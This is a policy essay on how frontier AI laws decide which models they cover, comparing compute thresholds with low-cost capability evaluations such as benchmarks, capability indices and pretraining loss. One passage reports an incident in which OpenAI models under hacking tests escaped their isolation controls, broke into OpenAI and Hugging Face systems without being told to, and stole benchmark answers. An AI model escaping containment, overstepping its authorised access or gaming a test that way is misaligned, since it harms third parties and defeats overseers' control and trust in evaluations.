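# Writing AI laws that let technical standards adopt low-cost capability evaluation

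## How AI laws decide which models they cover

The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have laws that place extra duties on the developers of a small number of AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays. Companies and American lawmakers usually call the most capable of these models frontier models, while the EU calls them "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

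Any law of this kind needs a coverage test, a rule that decides which models or developers its duties apply to. The tests now in force rely heavily on the amount of computation used to train a model, and the statutes themselves set the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and 10^26 in the three states. A legislature could instead describe the kind of model it is concerned about and let a regulator or standards body choose a low-cost test of what models can do, and revise that test as models change.

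### Why a small group of models

The European Commission explains the EU's category by the scale of possible harm. Its examples include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that people fail to control. The American state laws have a similar aim. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* summarizes their idea of catastrophe as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data also matter, but other laws cover them based on how people use an AI system, regardless of who built it.

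Nobody can list in advance everything that a model more advanced than its predecessors will be able to do, and some of its abilities may stay unknown for a while after training ends. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats this unpredictability as one of the main justifications for having a frontier category. Older and weaker models, which many people have already used and tested, hold fewer surprises. Applying the same duties to them would be expensive, and regulators would learn little from it.

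Some critics doubt that AI laws should decide coverage model by model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so part of a system's ability and danger comes from outside any single model. This is a serious objection, and no coverage test for models fully answers it. But evaluators can at least test the capability of a whole system, including its tools, which a count of training operations leaves out.

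### Sorting models before the evidence is in

Duties to assess risks or guard a model against theft are useful only if they apply before the harm happens, so the law must decide which models to cover while there is little evidence of how dangerous they are. Before training, there is no model to test. Testing is possible after training, but EU legislators accepted in *Recital 111* of the AI Act that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. Requiring proof of danger before covering a model would also be circular, because the proof would come from a risk assessment, which the law requires only for covered models.

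Lawmakers use stand-ins for risk instead. *Legal Considerations* describes how the amount of computation stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Each substitution loses some accuracy but lets a legislature apply the law earlier. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but can measure capability only once there is a trained model, and may never be able to measure risk very precisely.

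### Compute, evaluations and kinds of rule

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with decimal places, such as 2.5 × 1.2. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training compute is 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That model would be above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

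A FLOP figure in these laws is the total number of floating-point operations performed. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second, which is a measure of speed. Even specialists confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the unit in the US bills as operations per second. Under that reading, a threshold would measure how fast a computer is, regardless of how long it ran.

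A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A cheap evaluation can use a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks or questions. For example, a developer gives the model a few hundred programming problems, and a script counts how many of the answers run correctly. In an expensive evaluation, a team of specialists might spend weeks trying to get the model to break into a mock company network.

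A framework law sets aims, duties and powers and leaves technical detail to later rules or standards. The EU's AI Act works this way for the most advanced models. According to CSIS, the act gives their developers four broadly worded duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, and a separate, voluntary code of practice describes what a developer might do in practice.

A delegated rule is a binding rule that a regulator or minister makes under a power in a statute. *Legal Considerations* gives an American example of a delegated rule that settled coverage where the statute had left it unclear. Congress authorized the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but defined the term too loosely to settle every dispute about which motors were small. In 2010 the department issued a rule covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers'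 association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower is not small, and lost.

A technical standard is a written specification of a method or requirement, which a recognised body adopts through a set procedure. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the state's building standards, which require steps to be at most 7.5 inches high and at least 10 inches deep. A standard usually has no legal force until a law or regulator requires people to follow it or rewards them for doing so. A standard for testing AI models would have to specify just as concretely which tasks the model attempts, how many tries it gets, what tools it may use and what score counts.

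### Two ways to be wrong

A coverage test can cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Lawyers call these errors overinclusion and underinclusion, and statisticians call them false positives and false negatives. A test based on training compute is likely to make some errors of both kinds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that more training compute generally means more capability and more potential risk, but that some models trained with a lot of compute may be of little concern and some trained with much less may pose significant risks.

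Overinclusion first burdens the developer, which has to write risk frameworks, undergo audits and file reports for a model that poses no threat. Customers will bear some of that burden through higher prices or later releases. The Center for Data Innovation adds that a category full of ordinary models no longer singles out exceptional ones, which makes the whole regime less targeted. Underinclusion exposes the public to harm, including people who have never used the model. They cannot easily object in advance because they cannot know which model will hurt them, while a developer can estimate its compliance costs and present them to a legislator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, observes that different groups may be willing to tolerate different errors.

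A wider test misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. Suppose 100 new models appear in a year and 5 deserve close scrutiny. A wide test covers 30 models, including all 5, so it needlessly burdens the developers of 25 harmless models. A narrow test covers 6 models, including 3 of the 5, so it needlessly burdens the developers of 3 harmless models and misses 2 dangerous ones. Let c be the cost of covering a harmless model and m the expected cost of missing a dangerous one. Errors cost 25c under the wide test and 3c + 2m under the narrow one, so the wide test is better whenever m is more than 11 times c. Engineers can't determine the ratio of m to c, because it depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is, and how far the duties would reduce the chance of it. A legislature that lets a technical body choose the test should therefore say something about the balance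 it wants. The weight of the duties also matters, because if coverage at first means only a cheap further test, c is small and a wide test is easy to defend.

Any threshold will look arbitrary for models just above or below it. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on a draft of the California report, compares it to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which nobody can prove is better than 66. The comments also point out that a threshold can come to cover large models that prove manageable while missing smaller models that deserve attention because training methods have improved. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Reducing both requires a measure that tracks danger more closely, or provisions that supplement the threshold, such as exemptions and lighter tiers of duty.

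### Coverage, duties and proof of compliance

People debating AI standards often confuse three questions: which developers the law covers, what those developers must do, and how they show that they have done it. A building code, for example, might cover houses but exempt garden sheds. It might require stairs that people can climb safely, and an inspector would then measure the stairs to show that they comply.

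Disagreement over frontier AI rules is mostly about coverage. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four duties in all of them: to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The nine differ in the model sizes, kinds of company and range of harms they cover. There is also disagreement about how to prove compliance, chiefly over whether a developer may test its own model or must bring in an outsider.

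A technical standard could in principle answer any of the three questions, though the EU's code of practice mostly addresses duties and proof. Coverage is easy to confuse with the other two because a capability evaluation can play a part in each. It can determine whether the law covers a model, the law can require the developer to run it, and its results can be evidence that the developer's safeguards work. Each use has different requirements. An evaluation that decides coverage must be cheap enough to run on many models, but some false alarms are acceptable because a high score leads to a closer look. A short benchmark would be far too weak as evidence of safety.

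### A fixed number or a later test

A numerical threshold in a statute provides certainty. A developer can work out before training whether a planned model will cross it, and a court can apply it without forming a view about AI. But such thresholds become outdated. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself stopped being a useful measure, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years.

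Compute thresholds for AI are already becoming outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, finds that any fixed threshold will cover a large number of models unless legislators raise it over time. Some of the most capable models, meanwhile, fall below the thresholds. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some at the leading edge, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

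A test that the statute leaves to a later rule or standard can keep up with such changes, provided that somebody writes it, somebody pays for it and the people it affects trust it. Developers must also be able to find out what the test is, or it will not help them, however up to date it is. A US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shows how much work it takes to meet these conditions. The order sets up a voluntary scheme for early government access to the most capable models and contains no compute figure. Coverage depends on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and did not make clear what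 resources would go into developing the benchmark, or which organisations should develop it. By October the government still had not published its framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

Arnold and Bernardo identify three common worries about letting an agency revise a law's scope: that changes will take companies by surprise, that the agency will apply the law to models its drafters never had in mind, and that it will lack the staff or knowledge to do the job. They think all three can be managed with fixed review dates, a clause stating the law's purpose, and proper funding.

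Measuring capabilities may be the harder part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on tests by the evaluation group METR and warn that measurement is becoming more difficult, which suggests that a capability test will need revising over time. The other technical measures offer no obvious replacement for compute either. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training, and finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

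A legislature can combine methods. American statutes often define a term broadly and let an agency issue a narrower definition, so that the legislature sets the purpose and the agency keeps the details current. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a broad definition that would suit the statute: general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best across a wide set of capability benchmarks. That wording would go out of date more slowly than a FLOP count, but it would not cover any models in practice until someone chose the benchmarks.

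## Training compute as the statutory threshold

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. The size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model reads a token. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. That gives a rule of thumb:

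training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Many newer models are sparse, meaning each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula then includes only those.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the developer also has to know what share of their rated speed the chips achieved.

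The two methods can give different results. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. A run that falls below the American threshold by the formula, at 9 × 10^25 operations, would then exceed it by the chips' own records, at 1.2 × 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, acknowledges that there is no standard method but argues that the details matter little, because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a discrepancy of a third amounts to less than three months of growth. That is a fair answer for a legislator choosing a round number, but it doesn't help a developer whose two counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

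### Why legislators chose it

The 10^26 figure entered American policy in October 2023 through an executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report training runs above it to the government. Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for such thresholds the following year. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as its training compute grows. Models that make fewer of these errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures matter more.

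Their other arguments are practical. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, at almost no cost. A company that rents out chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which reduces the danger. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold affects only companies that can afford to comply.

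California's legislature wanted similar qualities. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department, when it reviews the state's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention and triggers testing, with the test results determining which safeguards the developer needs. They accepted that capability evaluations track risk more closely than compute does, but thought them too difficult, and too late in a model's development, to serve as the first filter.

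### The same capability for less compute

Researchers keep finding better data, model designs and training methods, so a given level of ability takes less computation each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allowed comparisons between models that had never taken the same tests. It estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

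If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls sixfold a year, a level that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A legislature could lower the threshold to keep covering that level, but a tenfold cut, from the American figure to the European one, would make up for only about 15 months of progress (log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years). A legislature that amended its law every two years would have to divide the threshold by 36 each time. The sixfold estimate is uncertain, but a fixed threshold would also become outdated at other rates. A tenfold cut would last about 25 months if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and 12 months if it fell tenfold.

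Efficiency gains may now contribute more to AI progress than growth in compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% to 80% of the total. That is a guess, but the two growth rates above give a similar figure. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and compute fourfold, efficiency supplies about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

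Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. They were responding to the researcher Sara Hooker, who had warned in 2024 that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency may well arrive gradually, but it is very fast compared with legislation.

A legislature has to decide what its law is meant to cover before anyone can tell whether its compute threshold is out of date. If the law is concerned with a particular danger, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because smaller and smaller training runs will be able to produce such a model. If the law is concerned with whichever models are the most advanced at the time, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler give further reasons for raising it: regulators may learn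 that the models above it are fairly safe, and cheaper chips will bring less wealthy developers into its scope.

### Capability that the count misses

A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which researchers call distillation. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability with less computation because it learns from answers the large one has already worked out. Suppose the large model has a trillion parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then generates 5 trillion tokens of training material at about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 10^25 FLOP. A small model with 200 billion parameters trains on this material and 10 trillion other tokens, which takes another 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the law counts the compute used to generate the material, the small model's total is 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, far below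 the American threshold, although the developer could not have made it without the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model. The developer has cut the compute without a proportionate loss of capability, which weakens the argument that evasion is self-defeating.

Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty. In this later stage of training, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding the later stages from the compute count. In 2024 these stages usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, the initial stage, when a model learns from a large body of text. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. They also pointed out that research on scaling laws covered only pretraining, and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Yet they cited estimates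 that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

Their recommendation now looks wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in about April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning and with the rise of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The timing does not prove that reinforcement learning was the cause, but reinforcement learning is a leading candidate, and a threshold based on pretraining alone would ignore it.

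Reasoning models also use computation after training. If the model with 200 billion parameters writes a million tokens of working on one problem, it uses 4 × 10^17 FLOP, about one part in 45 million of its training compute. Whoever runs the model can use a hundred times more on a harder problem, and a count of training operations doesn't measure the extra ability that results. Adding this later computation to the count would be awkward, because the same model would have a different total for every task.

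### Gaps in the legal count

How much a compute threshold misses also depends on which operations the law counts. The California Department of Technology quotes a fairly broad definition that covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It also counts integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations, which almost all AI training currently uses.

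California's wording leaves a gap when two companies work on the same model. A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute on a frontier model to cross the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and another downloads it and adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but on a natural reading neither company is a frontier developer. The rule sensibly protects a small firm that adapts somebody else's large model, but it would equally protect two large firms that split the training between them.

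Distillation creates another gap. California's list does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model or to generate the training material. The EU's Recital 111 does mention synthetic data generation, which would add 10^25 in the example above but still leave out the teacher's 2 × 10^26. A law that counted the teacher's compute in full would cover every small model distilled from a large one, including many weak models.

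Compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to count even when the law plainly includes it. A model may write 64 answers to a problem while the developer trains on only a few of them. The total is much smaller if it includes only the operations that adjust the parameters, and not those that generate the discarded answers. California's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems to include both kinds of operation, but a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise. It is also unclear whether abandoned training runs count, since a developer may learn a great deal from them without reusing any of their parameters. A published counting method could settle many of these disputes, but it would not change how much capability a developer can get from each operation.

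### Frontier models below 10^26

Sam McCandlish's disclosure of 4 December 2026 about the Claude models is the clearest evidence so far that a frontier model can fall under the American threshold. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that many of the models took far less than 10^26 operations to train, and that McCandlish thinks people tend to overestimate the compute behind them.

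If those figures match the statutory count, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" in California. They may not match exactly, because 机器之心 describes them as the compute for a single training run, while California's definition also counts compute used for later modifications. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if just one of its models crossed the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the AI Act may well cover many of the same models.

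The disclosure also bears on the claim that outsiders can check compute, because public estimates for these models had been too high. Heim and Koessler had in mind a company that supplies the chips and records their use, and such a company could still check. A regulator without those records would have had trouble telling whether a Claude model was above or below the 10^26 threshold.

McCandlish has also remarked that a serious incident fell outside the rules under a 10^26 threshold. It happened in July 2026 and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them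 to target Hugging Face. According to Saunders in *AIPolitics 25*, the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, were being tested on a public benchmark of about 900 hacking tasks and broke in to steal the answers. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), one expert describes the system working independently over a weekend and combining several attacks on previously unknown software flaws.

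Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. But compute may not have been the reason, because the reporting duty also depends on the kind of harm. As signed in 2025, the law makes loss of control over a frontier model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in to computer systems need not cause either. The incident is good evidence of a gap in SB 53, but it is weak evidence against the 10^26 figure until somebody establishes how much compute was used to train the models.

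Other laws may still apply, but a lawsuit like the one California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November begins only after the damage. The suit argues that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI had already asked the state to strengthen SB 53 when the suit was filed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

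### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, the largest run in four years will use 256 times as much compute as the largest today.

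Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to treat the near-term projections with caution. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so anyone counting models must partly rely on estimates, and the estimates for Claude were too high. The longer-term trend is safer to rely on, because it requires only that developers keep spending more on training or that chips keep improving. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, likewise says more models could cross the state's threshold over time and bring more developers into the law's scope.

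The forecasts indicate that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of efficiency gains and roughly double the number of models covered in 2028. Some of the added models would not be the efficient ones the legislature wanted to cover. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* observes that a static threshold misses efficient new models while still catching older, inefficient ones.

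Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Under their median forecast, this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That solves the problem of numbers for a law concerned with the most advanced models. But it would still miss a leading model that used unusually little compute, and if one company carried out a single enormous run, all its competitors could fall outside the law.

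### Sparing small developers

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure but argue that the alternatives would be worse for small companies. Transformer's late-2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responded to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had questioned whether regulation should depend on the number of computations at all. The essay points out that direct tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive. If every new model had to be tested, developers would run thousands of tests on ones that foreseeably pose no risk, and many start-ups could not afford to comply. A compute threshold exempts those start-ups without any testing.

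Transformer limits the argument to risks from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon develop. It assumes that these abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because the leading language models had consistently had the largest training runs. It therefore proposes a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5, which regulators could raise if tests of models above it found nothing dangerous.

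The 2026 evidence counts against relying on a fixed number. The disclosure shows that a model can advance the frontier without reaching a figure that American policymakers first adopted in 2023. It does not show that compute has stopped mattering, since Anthropic's models may still have used more than most of their competitors. Transformer anticipated some of this when it discussed o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It suggested counting reinforcement learning or the computation spent on answers, or covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. It called these options, especially the last, a bit of a fudge. The last also requires a capability test to determine which models are similar.

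A compute threshold exempts small developers, and a start-up that cannot pay for 10^26 operations knows without legal advice that it is exempt. Revenue and spending thresholds can also exempt small developers at low cost. California already has a separate category for frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that does not use compute and instead covers companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. A company knows its revenue and spending at least as well as its training compute. Transformer objects that the money spent on a model tracks its performance less closely than compute does. That objection is strong if spending has to identify the dangerous models, but it matters much less if spending only exempts small companies and a capability test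 identifies the dangerous models.

An exemption for small companies has a drawback, whichever measure sets it. Efficiency is improving sixfold a year, so a capability that only the richest developers can afford today will take a thirty-sixth of the compute in two years. By then, some exempt companies may be able to build the kind of model that worried the legislature.

Transformer also assumed that the alternative to compute was a full evaluation of every new model. A short automated test would cost far less, and the law could require it only of companies above a certain size. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Read literally, these recommendations would extend testing to the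 start-ups that a compute threshold now exempts, so the cost of a test will matter even more if California follows them.

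## Low-cost ways to measure a model's capabilities

A screening evaluation is a cheap capability test used only to decide which models need a full evaluation, in which experts study a model's dangerous abilities in depth. A regulator could screen models with a short benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, a measure of how well a model predicts text, or a short test in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. All cost very little compared with training a model, but they differ in how early a developer can run them and which abilities they don't measure.

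### Short benchmarks

In the simplest screening test, a model answers a set of questions and a script works out the share it got right. The questions are usually a sample from a larger pool, so the score depends partly on which ones the tester happened to draw. For a random draw of n questions and a true score of p, the typical size of this error, which statisticians call the standard error, is:

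standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a model can answer 70% of the pool. With 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. With 1,000 questions it is 1.4 points, so ten times as many questions make the score only about three times as precise. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so this model would probably score between 61% and 79% on 100 questions and between 67% and 73% on 1,000.

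A tester can estimate a model's score more precisely from 100 questions by using earlier models' answers to choose them. Those answers show which questions are easy, which are hard, and which ones models tend to get right or wrong together. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions has 400 easy, 300 medium and 300 hard ones, and a new model can answer 95% of the easy ones, 60% of the medium and 10% of the hard. Its true score is 59%. Drawing 100 questions at random would give a standard error of 4.9 points. Drawing exactly 40 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard questions would cut that to 3.4 points, because the mix of difficulty would no longer vary by chance. A random draw would need about 205 questions to do as well. Smaller groups reduce the error further. If models nearly always get a group of questions all right or all wrong, the tester can ask one question from the group and weight it by the group's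 size.

The method assumes that a new model resembles the old ones. A model trained mostly on biology might find the "hard" biology questions easy, and the error in its score on the short test would then be larger than the formula's estimate. The formula also measures only the error from randomly choosing questions, so a score on a thousand questions about an irrelevant subject would also have a small standard error.

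Developers already screen models with short benchmarks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on the practices of the leading AI companies, describes developers running part of a large benchmark first and the rest only if the early results come close to an area of concern. This is sensible because precision matters only near the threshold. If the concern starts at 60%, a model that scores 30% on 100 questions is more than six standard errors below it, and running another 900 questions would waste money.

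### Capability indices

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so it can't compare a weak model with a very strong one. A capability index gets around this by estimating one number for a model's general ability from its scores on many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different papers. Its central formula is:

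P(correct) = logistic(a(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%.

Epoch AI starts with a large table of models and benchmarks, with many cells empty because nobody ran that model on that test. It then computes the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, a long critique of AI measurement, that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the same index.

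Placing a new model takes only a few scores once the benchmarks have their values. Rearranging the formula gives the ability that a score of p implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Suppose a new model scores 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1. That implies an ability of about 150, as does a score of 27% on a benchmark with difficulty 160 and the same slope. If the model then scores 60% on a steeper benchmark, with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, that score implies an ability of 152, and the ability that best fits all three scores is between 150 and 152. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that any subset of the benchmarks will produce an estimate, so the tester need not run all of them or use the same ones each time.

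A small subset produces a rougher estimate, and the published margins of error are wide enough to matter in a law. In Epoch's table of models released up to December 2025, Qwen3-Max scores 145, with a range from 139.5 to 152.5. That range extends from below the score of o1, a model from a year earlier, to above the score of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 and GPT-5.1 scores 150.3, so a cut-off at 150 would separate them even though their ranges overlap almost completely.

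Because Epoch estimates model scores and benchmark values together, adding a benchmark can also change the scores of models that have not changed. This could push a developer's model from last year across a legal threshold. A standard could prevent this by freezing the benchmarks' values between scheduled revisions.

Using an index also means assuming that one number can describe a model. Lewis, though critical of the index in other ways, agrees that this assumption holds fairly well, because models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others, much as people do on mental tests. The assumption is weakest for specialised models. A model that is excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else would get a mediocre score.

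### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks need a model that can follow instructions and answer questions, but a developer can measure pretraining loss earlier, during pretraining. The tester shows the model a passage it has never seen and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.46. A better predictor has a lower loss. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because raising e to that power gives perplexity, another common measure, which here is 4.3.

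On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, so the quality of the predictions tracks progress better than a list of separate skills would. Kaplan describes limits under which each company would agree not to go past a certain loss until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models.

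Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Loss has an advantage over training compute because it reflects many of the efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses, but it doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's 4 December reply to Pachocki, which compares OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. Epoch's public scores, in the last column, show the same pattern.

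| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128 to 130, depending on version |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3, so a coverage test with a loss cut-off of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that OpenAI's loss also barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch's index rose from 126 to 152 between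 the same two models.

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to put a lower bound on its capabilities but not an upper bound. A low loss could therefore be a good reason for a coverage test to include a model, but a high loss would be a poor reason to exempt one.

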